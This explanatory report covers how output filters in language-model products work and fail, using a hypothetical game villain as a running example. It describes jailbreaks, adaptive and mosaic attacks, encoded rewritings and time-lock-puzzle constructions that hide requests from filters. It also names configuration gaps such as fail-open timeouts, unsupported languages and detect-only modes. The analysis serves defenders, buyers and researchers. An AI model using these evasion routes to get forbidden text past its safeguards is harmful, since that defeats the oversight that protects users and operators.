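# Reliability of output filters in language model applications under adversarial prompting

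## What an output filter is and who has to rely on one

An output filter is a component of a software product that checks text a language model has generated before the user receives it. If a reply appears to break the product's rules, such as a ban on sexual content in a children's game, the filter can block it, replace it or pass it to a person for review. Companies build language models, which are programs that write text in reply to whatever a user types, into chatbots, customer-service desks, tutoring tools and video games. They rely on filters because the model writes each reply on the spot, so nobody at the company knows beforehand what a given user will see.

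Some users try to get forbidden text past the filter out of curiosity, for fun or because they want the text. Filters differ widely in how well they block these attempts, and many of the businesses that depend on a filter had no part in building it. App stores, game storefronts and retailers are even further removed, because they offer the public products that another company wrote, often with a filter from a third company.

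### The filter among the other guardrails

Developers use "guardrails" for all the measures around a model in a product: written instructions to the model, refusal training, input filters, output filters and monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks and safeguards, separates a first line of defence, which developers build into the model during training, from a second line of external safeguards that work while the product runs. Output filters belong to the second line.

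Refusal training changes what a model is likely to write. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, collects human ratings of its replies, and adjusts it until it usually declines forbidden requests. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that such training gives only statistical guarantees, because the training examples are a sparse sample of a practically unlimited range of conversations. An output filter acts on the text after the model has written it, and a developer can replace the filter without retraining the model. Google recommends filters to developers because even a model with safety tuning and a well-designed prompt can produce harmful text.

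An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers it. Blocking a bad request avoids generating a reply, but the filter has to predict from the request whether the reply would be acceptable. For example, a player may innocently ask a game character how his brother died and get a reply far too graphic for the game's audience. An output filter checks the reply itself, but a reply can look harmless when the filter doesn't see what the user asked three messages earlier. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a methodology for comparing the security of AI models, therefore recommends that both input and output filters take the conversation history into account. It also advises against using text filters as the only protection, because disguised or indirect phrasing often gets past them.

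Combining these measures helps less than one would expect from multiplying their failure rates. Suppose a model produces forbidden text in 1 of 100 attempts, and its filter misses 1 of 100 forbidden texts. Forbidden text would then get through in 1 of 10,000 attempts, but only if the filter catches texts that slipped past the model's training as reliably as it catches others. Filters range from word lists to second language models, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cautions that model-based detectors may fail together with the model they monitor. If the same disguise works on both, forbidden text could get through in close to 1 of 100 attempts.

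Some harms also develop over a whole conversation and don't appear in any single reply. Ramnauth and colleagues describe conversations in which a product drifts, one acceptable message at a time, into a role it should never have taken on, such as a tutor that becomes a confidant. A filter that scores each reply separately can't detect this drift.

### Scripted and unscripted dialogue

Game characters are a useful case because, until recently, writers scripted all their lines and a reviewer could read them before release. Under the *Ratings Process* of the ESRB, the board that rates games in North America, the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire and submits a video that includes the most extreme content. At least three trained raters then review the video. According to an older ESRB summary, publishers often submitted scripts and lyric sheets too. The board explained in an interview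 with the trade publication Game Developer that video captures dialogue poorly, while a script also lets raters see how often strong language occurs. This process works because the text is finite and doesn't change after the raters have seen it.

In *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 research papers on game characters and similar agents driven by language models. They note that a small change in context can alter a reply even when the developer sets the model's randomness to zero, and that the provider may update or retire the model. They conclude that standard quality assurance does not work on unscripted output, which is generated while the product runs and differs every time, and that a studio cannot guarantee a content rating for it.

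Whether a developer has to rely on an output filter depends on when the text is generated, not on whether a machine wrote it. One system in the review used a language model to write several emotional variants of each line before launch, and a simple algorithm picked among them during play, so a reviewer could read every line in advance. Valve also separates pre-generated from live-generated content in its *Content Survey*, the form developers complete before selling a game on the Steam storefront, and asks them to describe their guardrails only for live-generated content.

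A reviewer can only sample live text, and a person cannot approve each reply as it appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls human oversight impractical for chat applications with millions of users, where decisions come too quickly. The output filter now does the checking that a person used to do by reading scripts.

### A game on a storefront

Suppose a storefront sells a fantasy game in which a language model generates the dialogue of the villain, a warlord. Players have 2 million conversations with the warlord each month. The game's studio rents the model from one company and the filter from another, and the storefront did not build the game, the model or the filter.

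The figure of two million conversations a month is invented but plausible. Mian and colleagues consider a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges a day, which comes to 50 million model calls a day. If each conversation with the warlord contains ten replies, the filter has to check 20 million replies a month. At two minutes per conversation, reading every conversation would take about 67,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 400 people. A reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations covers 0.05 per cent of the month's total.

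Five parties have a hand in what a player finally sees.

| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the warlord's model | The model's training and its own test results | The model, its refusal training, any protections it keeps permanently on |
| Filter supplier | The company that sells the filter | The filter's workings, training data and test results | The filter, including updates after the game's release |
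| Application developer | The studio | Its own instructions, the conversations it logs, the filter's verdicts | The instructions, the filter's settings, what happens after a block |
| Distributor | The storefront | The studio's description, the playable game, players' complaints | Whether and on what terms the game stays on sale |
| User | The player | The replies that arrive | The next message |

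One company may fill two of these roles, as Google and Microsoft do when they supply both a model and its filters, but knowledge of the system is still divided. Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. An outside auditor sees a moderation service as a single component, while its supplier knows that it contains a model, further filters, review queues and a layer of customisation. Tests of the finished application may therefore show that something went wrong but not why. If the warlord uses a slur, the storefront cannot tell whether the provider updated the model, the studio loosened a setting, or the filter never covered that language.

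The studio's settings can make two installations of the same filter behave quite differently. A filter typically gives each text a score and treats the text as a violation if the score is above some threshold. Google lets developers choose the threshold for each category of content. Its *Safety settings* gives the example of video game dialogue, where a developer may decide to allow more material rated as dangerous. The adjustable filters are off by default. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes separate protections that no developer can switch off, which cover severe harms such as child exploitation. Microsoft lets developers choose a severity level and, for models it sells directly, allows only approved customers to turn a filter off. A studio can also have Microsoft return the category, severity and filtering decision for each text. The storefront gets none of this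 information unless the studio shares it, so if a studio says only that it uses a well-known filter, the storefront can't tell how strict the filter is or even whether it is on.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, for the limited view that companies have beyond their direct contractual partners. The storefront has a contract with the studio, but it may well know little about the company that supplies the filter.

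That complicates any attempt to hold one party responsible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that placing the whole regulatory burden on a single party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same mismatch where software providers have shifted risk management onto their users. The storefront's one real power is to refuse or remove the game, but that power is blunt, and reviewers have little time to decide when to use it. Dent (2026), in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*, reported that Valve was trying to clear a backlog of approvals after a flood of new games, many made with AI.

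### Attacks and errors

The terms for attacks on a filter are easiest to learn from a rule that can be broken without hurting anyone. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to an assigned role, includes written rules for a game villain. One is that he must stay in character and never acknowledge that he is in a game. Suppose the warlord has that rule and the filter enforces it.

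Adversarial prompting means writing inputs to get output that the product's rules forbid. For example, a player might try to make the warlord admit that he is a computer program. A player who asks how to save the game and gets a helpful answer about menus has also received forbidden output, but wasn't trying to break the rules. Filters have to handle both cases, and the second is usually easier to plan for.

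A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets forbidden output past the guardrails, as when the warlord discusses his own programming and the player reads it. NIST defines the word by purpose, as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", which would also count failed attempts. The narrower sense is more useful for measuring a filter, because the measure should count the forbidden output that reached the player.

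A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain. For example, a player might find a single approach that makes the warlord explain the game's rules, reveal his instructions and chat about his developers, with only the topic changed each time. Each study sets its own cut-off for "most". Universal jailbreaks matter more than isolated ones because thousands of people can copy the method once one person finds it.

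An adaptive attacker changes the attack according to what the guardrails blocked. Our teenage player notices that certain answers come back as a stock line about the warlord's impatience, infers that the filter replaced them, and tries a different approach. A fixed list of test messages doesn't adapt in this way, so a filter can pass every test on the list and still fail against one persistent player.

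A filter makes two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of violating texts that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable texts that it stops. Suppose testers collect 200 replies in which the warlord breaks character and 10,000 in which he does not. If the filter passes 10 of the 200, its miss rate is 5 per cent, and if it blocks 50 of the 10,000, its false-block rate is 0.5 per cent. Across 20 million replies a month, nearly all of them acceptable, that false-block rate would remove about 100,000 good lines. Villains' lines are especially likely to be blocked wrongly, because a filter may mistake a threat inside the story for a real one. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), a study of role-played villains, notes that content filtering can weaken a model's expressiveness. Lowering the filter's threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable lines,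 and raising it does the reverse.

The number of violations that reach players depends on both the filter's miss rate and how many violations the model produces. If the warlord breaks character in 1 reply out of 1,000, he does so 20,000 times a month, and at a 5 per cent miss rate 1,000 of those replies get through. Attackers increase both numbers by provoking more violations and looking for wordings that the filter misses. A miss rate measured on ordinary players is therefore a poor guide to the rate under attack.

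### Two questions about one filter

The studio and the storefront both need to know whether the filter works against people trying to defeat it. Mian and colleagues cite a study of *Vaudeville*, a mystery game with AI characters, whose players jailbroke the characters and shared working methods. Only 2 of the 42 papers in the review built guardrails that operate during play, while 37 relied on instructions to the model about its role, which take little effort to add and are easy to subvert. The review is weak evidence about commercial games, because the papers are academic and about half of them concern agents that players never interact with. It does suggest that a storefront should not assume that a game has a filter.

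The storefront has a harder time than the studio judging how reliable the filter is. It can play the game, read the studio's description and collect complaints. It can also commission tests, though NIST warns that tests measure vulnerability at one moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find. A sound filter and a badly configured one might both get through an afternoon of trial conversations without a failure, and the storefront could not tell them apart from those results.

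## How an output filter reaches its decision

An output filter applies a written rule to one piece of text, and the result depends on choices that the filter's supplier and the studio make. Suppose a player insults the warlord and he answers, "I will burn your village before the moon rises." The filter has to decide, usually in under a second, whether the player may see that line.

### From written rule to action

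The studio first writes a policy on what the game may and may not show. Suppose it allows threats inside the story and forbids gore, slurs and sexual content. The filter applies the policy as a list of categories, and in many products the supplier has already fixed that list. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes four main categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The violence category includes language about weapons, so it covers much of what a warlord talks about. None of the four covers the rule that he must never admit to being in a game, so a studio that wants to enforce it needs a second filter.

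The application then passes text to the filter. Some filters receive only the reply and may misclassify the line about the village as a real threat, while exchange classifiers also receive the conversation that led to the reply. Input checks also differ in how much of the conversation they receive. By default, Microsoft runs its harm categories on only the latest user message, so that check doesn't cover the player's earlier messages.

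The filter scores the text in each category, but what the scores measure varies by product. In its Gemini API, through which developers use its models, Google rates only the probability that a text is unsafe, not its severity. Google gives the example that "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second sentence worse. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a version that combines probability with severity by default. Microsoft rates severity on four levels, from safe to high. If two suppliers both rate the warlord's line "medium", one may mean that the line is fairly likely to be violent and the other that it is moderately violent.

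The verdict depends on the studio's threshold. At 0.7, a line that scores 0.6 for violence reaches the player. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues point out in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (2026) that commercial filters often return only a yes or no, or a coarse level. If the filter is a general language model following instructions and returns no score, the developer can only reword the instructions. This is harder than moving a threshold because the developer has to test each new wording to find out whether it makes the filter stricter, whereas lowering a threshold never makes it more lenient.

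Finally, the application acts on the verdict. Google returns an error without the blocked text, and Microsoft marks the reply as filtered and normally withholds it. The studio's own code sets what the player sees instead, perhaps a stock line about the warlord's impatience. Amazon's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions: blocking the text, masking personal details such as names and email addresses, or only recording what the filter found. A studio that wants a person to review doubtful replies has to build that step itself.

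The studio can also have the model write a new reply after each block. This keeps the conversation going but gives an attacker another chance each time. Suppose an attack makes half of the model's replies violate the rules, and the filter misses 10 per cent of violations. Then 5 per cent of the attacker's attempts succeed if the game shows a stock line after each block, and about 9 per cent succeed if the model writes new replies until one passes.

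### Five designs

Output filters range from word lists to general-purpose language models. They differ mainly in what they base their decisions on, how much computation each check takes and how a developer changes the rules.

| Design | What it works from | Cost of a check | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The words in the text | Almost nothing | Edit the list |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The text, and patterns learned from labelled examples | Low | Label new examples and retrain |
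| Safety-tuned language model with fixed categories | Usually the user's message and the reply | Moderate | Retrain for a new category |
| Model that takes a policy at run time | The text and the developer's written policy | Moderate, or high if the model writes out its reasoning | Rewrite the policy |
| General model prompted as a judge | The text and the developer's instructions | Depends on the model, often high | Rewrite the instructions |

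Word lists take little computation and behave predictably, and Microsoft still offers them alongside its classifiers, including a ready-made one for profanity. They miss harmful text that uses none of the listed words. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, tested a keyword list on 652 conversations, half of them harmful, and the list caught 32 per cent of the harmful ones. It included the word "kill", which may well appear several times in harmless fiction, such as a conversation with a warlord character.

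A fine-tuned classifier is a model that a supplier has trained further on texts that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Jawad and colleagues describe such classifiers as fast and cheap to run, but they depend on their training data, so a new policy requires new labels and more training. Safety-tuned language models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are larger and handle long text better, but they also learn a fixed set of categories. According to *LPG* (2026), the rules of real products change faster than models can be retrained.

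Newer filters avoid that delay by taking the policy as part of their input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two freely downloadable models that work this way. A developer writes a policy, including its categories and definitions, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. In March 2026 the company added ready-made policies for products that teenagers use (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar filter with more than 80 built-in risk types, which an operator can narrow, expand or replace while the product runs. With such a filter, the warlord's studio could write "he may threaten, but he may not describe injuries" and apply the rule the same day.

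OpenAI acknowledges that its policy-reading models, though flexible, can take a lot of time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Much of the delay comes from writing out the reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares a filter that writes out its reasoning with a version trained to skip that step. When the developer needed only the verdict, the version that skipped it was 133 times faster on single texts and about 23 times faster on batches of 50.

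A general model prompted as a judge needs no special training, so a studio can set one up in an afternoon. But small edits to the instructions can change its verdicts, according to Jawad and colleagues, so a studio that corrects one sentence in them has to test the whole filter again.

### Roblox Guard 1.0

*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a filter that the games platform Roblox built for a particular set of rules. Roblox made the filter, Roblox Guard 1.0, by fine-tuning a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. The filter receives the user's message, the reply and a list of categories with their definitions, and returns a verdict on whether the exchange breaks the rules.

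Roblox's policy has 25 categories. Some are familiar, such as child exploitation, hate speech, violent content and self-harm. Others are specific to running a platform: directing users to other sites, soliciting donations, paid random items, spam and misleading promotions. A filter with four general categories doesn't cover most of these. The right rule also depends on the audience. The researchers give the example of dating, which may be acceptable in a product for adults but is inappropriate in one for children.

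To teach the filter these rules, the team gave Roblox's policy document to a language model and had it write requests that might lead to violations. Other models answered the requests, and further models labelled the results. This produced about 174,000 of the 384,000 training examples, and the rest came from public collections. The team then tested the filter on 2,872 exchanges that policy experts had labelled. It scored 79.6 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct.

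When the researchers left out the machine-written examples and trained only on public data, the score fell to 20.3 per cent. This drop suggests that the filter's performance on Roblox's rules comes largely from training on those rules. The researchers say the filter can apply categories it was not trained on, and its results on other companies' tests give that claim some support, but a studio that gave it the warlord's rulebook could not assume similar results.

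The overall score also doesn't show how few test examples some categories have. The test set contains 14 examples of child exploitation and one of intellectual property violations. It contains none of religious content, promotional offers or harmful behaviour outside the platform, so it can't measure whether the filter recognises them.

Each check took about 870 milliseconds on average in Roblox's measurement, which allowed for 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A player waiting for a reply would notice that delay. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds for a filter whose model produces a single token as its verdict. The two teams used different equipment, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a short verdict can save a lot of time.

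### Checking text while it streams

Language models write a few characters at a time, and many products display the text as it arrives. If a filter waits for the finished reply, users see nothing until then. The extra wait may be slight for one of the warlord's short lines, but it can be many seconds for a page-long answer.

The usual compromise is to check the reply in pieces. In the default mode of Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service collects a chunk of text, checks it and releases it only if it passes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same default. Small chunks reach the user sooner but require more checks. For one streaming service, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters. The warlord's threat about the village has 47 characters and would fit into one chunk, but a sentence of more than 50 characters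 would not. The filter may release the harmless beginning of a sentence before the model has written the end. If it then blocks the next chunk, the player sees only part of the sentence.

Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode, which displays text immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, or roughly 170 words. Most lines of game dialogue are shorter than that, so the warlord could finish his reply before the signal arrived. Microsoft advises developers to then remove the offending text from the screen, but the player may already have read it. AWS does not support masking in this mode. Microsoft initially restricted asynchronous filtering to customers approved to modify their filters, but its later documentation lists all customers as eligible.

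Late detection is a bigger problem with voice, because a game can erase a line of text but can't take back a spoken one. If the game converts text into speech, the filter can check each sentence before the player hears it. Speech usually takes longer to play than text takes to generate, so the filter can check the second sentence while the first is playing, and only the first check adds a noticeable pause.

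A model that generates sound directly is harder to check. A text filter needs a transcript, which takes time to produce, may contain errors and leaves out tone. A line that looks harmless in a transcript can be sexual or menacing when spoken in an actor's voice. Standard filters may not cover audio at all. Microsoft's guardrail system, for example, excludes the input and output of audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

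### What a threshold costs

When violations are rare, a filter wrongly blocks many acceptable replies for each violation it catches. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the warlord's 2 million monthly conversations contains sexual content, and the filter misses 10 per cent of those and blocks 0.1 per cent of the acceptable ones.

There are 200 violating conversations, of which the filter catches 180 and misses 20. It also blocks about 2,000 of the 1,999,800 acceptable conversations. Only 180 of its roughly 2,180 blocks are right, or about 8 per cent. In general, if *v* is the share of conversations that violate the rules, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

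*v*(1 − *m*) / [*v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*f*].

The next table compares that setting with a stricter and a looser threshold. The error rates are invented, but a real filter would show the same pattern.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Caught | Missed | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 5% | 1% | 190 | 10 | about 20,000 | 0.9% |
| Original | 10% | 0.1% | 180 | 20 | about 2,000 | 8% |
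| Looser | 30% | 0.01% | 140 | 60 | about 200 | 41% |

Moving from the original threshold to the stricter one prevents 10 more violations a month but interrupts about 18,000 more innocent conversations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the type of harm. A studio might accept it for sexual content in a children's game and reject it for mild swearing in a game for adults, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category.

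A filter can be useful even if most of its blocks are wrong. At the original setting, one conversation in a thousand is wrongly blocked, and the player gets a stock line from the warlord. Automatically banning every player whose conversation triggered a block would be a serious mistake, though, because more than nine in ten of those bans would be unjustified.

Test results can mislead a buyer for the same reason. In the test by Broadhurst and colleagues, 98 per cent of the conversations that Llama Guard flagged were harmful. But half of the test conversations were harmful, and the figures imply that the filter flagged about 1 per cent of the acceptable ones. If it kept the same error rates in the warlord's game, only about 0.5 per cent of its flags would be correct. The real figure could be higher, because ordinary game chat may be easier to classify than the acceptable conversations in the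 test, but there is no reason to expect 98 per cent.

A buyer needs to know whether a supplier's rates are per reply or per conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of replies, and errors are independent, it interrupts about 1 per cent of ten-reply conversations. For an application with two million such conversations a month, that is about 20,000 interrupted conversations, compared with 2,000 if the 0.1 per cent rate were per conversation.

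### Settings that weaken a filter

These calculations apply only if the filter is running. Google's adjustable filters are off by default, and other products initially check only one side of the conversation. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* documents a connection between Amazon's filter and Kong's gateway, which passes requests between applications and models. Unless the developer changes the setting, this connection checks the user's input but not the model's replies.

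A filter can also run without blocking anything. AWS offers a detect mode for testing, in which the filter records violations but lets the text through. Microsoft has a similar annotate-only setting, but customers need approval to use it for the four main harm categories. If a studio forgot to switch from testing to blocking, the filter would appear to be working in the logs, but players would still see the violations it recorded.

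The same setting name can also mean opposite things in different products. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest strength and blocks even text that the filter rates as harmful with low confidence. In Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a threshold of "High" is the loosest level of active filtering and blocks only the most severe text. A studio that switched from Amazon to Microsoft and kept the "High" setting would therefore go from the strictest option to the loosest. Although "Low" flags the most text, Microsoft's guardrails overview labels it the least restrictive level, and its setup guide advises developers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds.

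In Microsoft's system, a guardrail assigned to an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) fully overrides the guardrail on the underlying model, so a strict filter on the model gives no protection if the agent's filter is loose. A developer can also attach a different filter configuration to a single request. An auditor who inspected only the model's settings would miss both changes.

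Gaps in coverage are harder to notice because the filter works normally elsewhere. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. Classic, the older of the two service levels, covers English, French and Spanish. The Standard level covers dozens more, and AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes it as more robust, but its word filters still cover only those three. If the studio releases a German version of the game and stays on Classic, the filter that worked in English may do little for German players. Coverage also depends on which model the application uses and how it connects to it. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists one connection point that doesn't support guardrails, and Microsoft notes that content filtering is unavailable for certain types of model.

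The studio also has to decide what happens when the filter fails to answer in time. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, which engineers call failing open. The response carries the same status code as a successful one, and only an error message inside it shows that the text wasn't filtered. The studio can make its game fail closed instead by checking for that message and showing a stock line, but the warlord would then repeat that line throughout a long outage.

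If the filter timed out on only 1 reply in 10,000, about 2,000 of the game's 20 million monthly replies would reach players unchecked. A storefront reviewer who held 1,000 trial conversations of ten replies each would see one unchecked reply on average, and it would almost certainly be acceptable and look like the others.

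## Why filters can be evaded and what theory proves about the limits

A filter that works as its supplier intended can still let forbidden text through when a user searches for its mistakes. Some of the reasons are engineering limits that a larger or better-trained filter would ease. Others may apply to any filter, and since 2023 several research groups have tried to prove which ones do.

### Where the gaps come from

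An output filter has less information than the user. Even an exchange classifier, which reads the whole conversation, has no access to what the user asked yesterday from another account or what he plans to do with the answer. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example of a request about how people break banks' encryption. The user could want a history, an academic discussion or instructions for an attack, and the context may not show which.

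Filters are also usually smaller than the models they guard, because a very large filter would add delay and expense to every reply. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that the largest Llama Guard model has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots. A model may therefore correctly interpret a dialect or an allusion that its filter misses.

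Most rules concern what a text means, but a filter's only input is the words. Harm may be implied rather than stated, or it may come from combining several replies that are each acceptable.

A filter learns from examples, and attackers deliberately write text unlike those examples, so a filter with a low average error rate can still fail often against them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows why this matters with a simple bound. If a share *α* of uses comes from attackers, an attacker gets forbidden text through with probability *σ*, and each success does at least *λ* damage, then the expected damage per use is at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the warlord's 2 million monthly conversations is an attack and 1 attack in 20 succeeds. Then there are 100 successful attacks a month, even if the filter never makes a mistake with an ordinary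 player.

Finally, attackers can adapt and retry, and a failed attempt may take only a few seconds. Successful methods also spread between products. Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, warns that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon in other systems that share it. A studio that rents a popular filter probably shares its weak points with the supplier's other customers.

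### Filtering by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that some of these gaps can never be closed. Their argument concerns rules about meaning, such as "does not explain how to commit a crime". They distinguish these from rules about form, such as "contains no slur from this list", which a computer can check exactly.

Language models write code, and a developer may want to block code that does harm. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, a program might perform a long calculation and delete the user's files only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could always determine whether such a program is harmful could also determine whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that, so no filter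 can judge every possible program correctly.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce replies of limited length. The theorem also concerns programs, not dialogue like the warlord's.

Amer and colleagues have since shown that, for a model that can produce every possible text, a filter can block all forbidden texts and no acceptable ones only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rule. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many acceptable ones.

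A filter that misjudges infinitely many texts may still make few errors in use, because the model may almost never write those texts. Amer and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary filter that holds a list of the texts a model is most likely to write, passes the acceptable ones and blocks everything else. This filter misses nothing, and if the list is long enough, it hardly ever blocks an acceptable reply. Nobody could compile such a list in practice, but because it could exist in principle, the theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. The theorem also doesn't apply once a product caps the length of replies, as any game would.

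For replies of limited length, Glukhov and colleagues have a separate argument, which rests on three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, any reversible rewriting of it is forbidden too, provided the reader can undo the rewriting.
2. The model can apply any rewriting that the user describes.
3. The filter judges the reply alone and doesn't know which rewritings the reader can undo.

Two people could agree that an acceptable sentence, such as "The moon is red tonight", stands for a forbidden one, such as a warlord character's admission that he is a computer program. A filter can't rule out that the reader has made such an agreement, so it has to treat the sentence about the moon as forbidden too. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so the only consistent policies are to permit everything or to permit nothing.

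The conclusion follows from its premises, but they are strong. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the models of 2023 made too many mistakes to apply any rewriting reliably, though today's models come closer. The assumption that the filter checks only the reply is easier to avoid, because a user who wants a rewriting normally has to describe it to the model, and an exchange classifier can read that description. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover filters that consider inputs and outputs together.

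The premise about reversible rewriting also fits some harms better than others. Dangerous instructions are just as dangerous after the reader decodes them. But a parent who objects to sexual content in a children's game is mostly worried that a child will come across it by accident, which isn't what happens when a player arranges a code with the warlord and deciphers the answer.

### Permitted pieces and a forbidden whole

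The same paper describes a problem that remains even if the filter judges every reply correctly. Suppose the warlord must never reveal which of his six courtiers is the traitor. A player asks, in separate conversations, where each courtier was on the night of the betrayal. Each answer is harmless by itself, but once five courtiers have alibis, the player knows that the sixth is the traitor.

A user can evade a filter by requesting parts of a forbidden text in separate conversations and then assembling them, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic. They argue that the meaning of a complex text depends on its parts and how they fit together, and that a useful model has to be allowed to supply many of those parts. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never processes the whole text. In the extreme case, two different permitted replies are enough to encode any message, as dots and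 dashes do in Morse code.

In the extreme case, a user who assembles a forbidden text from single letters learns nothing, because they must already know the text to put the letters in order. The danger is greatest when the user lacks the knowledge contained in the pieces but can work out how to combine them.

In a follow-up, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the attacker learns instead of judging each reply. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of *p* before the conversations and *q* afterwards, the leak is

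*q* × log(*q*/*p*).

With six equally likely suspects, *p* is 1/6. After one alibi, *q* rises to 1/5 and the leak is about 0.04, using natural logarithms. After five alibis, *q* is 1 and the leak is about 1.8, so several replies can together identify the culprit even if each would reveal very little on its own.

The researchers then prove that any filter that guarantees a low limit on this leak must withhold some information that honest users also want. Their example of such a filter sometimes returns an empty reply, and does so more often when a reply could leak more. In the warlord's game, the filter would have to suppress some alibis, even for players who were only enjoying the story.

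How much an attacker gains also depends on what they could do without the guarded model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines the gain as the attacker's success rate with the guarded model minus the success rate of a weaker model without guardrails. Splitting up a request brings a significant gain only on tasks too hard for the weaker model. Few people would assemble an insult from harmless pieces when they could write it themselves, so splitting matters much more for specialist knowledge than for most of what a game forbids.

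### When the filter has less computing power

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to study whether a filter can make any model safe without access to the model's internal workings. Their paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, is an earlier version of the 2026 paper on computational barriers. Its main theorem concerns input filters, and a related one covers output filters.

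The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes everyone else a set number of steps to solve, and the steps must come one after another, so extra computers don't help. In the standard version, the creator multiplies two large primes to get a number *n*. The solver starts from a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, to find

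*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

The creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. Cryptographers widely assume that the solver has no shortcut, but nobody has proved it.

The remaining premises are that the filter runs much faster than the model and lets innocent messages through, and that those innocent messages are varied. Under these conditions, the researchers show how to construct a model and a set of messages that get forbidden replies from it but that no fast filter can tell from innocent ones. Each message contains a forbidden request that can be read only by solving a puzzle, which the model has enough time to do but the filter does not.

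The theorem therefore shows that no filter can reliably protect every possible model if it is much weaker than the model it protects. It does not show that any particular model on the market is vulnerable. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, that the proof constructs a new, vulnerable model around an honest one.

The theorem also requires a large gap in computing power. If the model takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than *t*^*ε* steps, where *ε* is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If *ε* were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take well under a thousand. The gap is much smaller for a filter a tenth the size of its model. The theorem does not cover filters as powerful as the model, although the lecture notes add that clever inputs might fool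 those too.

The output-filter theorem is stronger but narrower. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, because it compares the filter's computing power with the computation needed to reveal the harm. The researchers construct a model whose replies look harmless to any efficient filter, and a measure of harm that reveals the damage only after a much longer computation. They give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients, where the harm might become apparent only after the company carried out the plan.

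Ball and colleagues acknowledge that, in their framework, an output filter is easy to build if people can easily tell whether a reply is harmful. Much of the content that worries a storefront is easy to recognize. If the warlord uses a slur, anyone can see the harm by reading the line, without a long computation to uncover it. Filters still miss slurs, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

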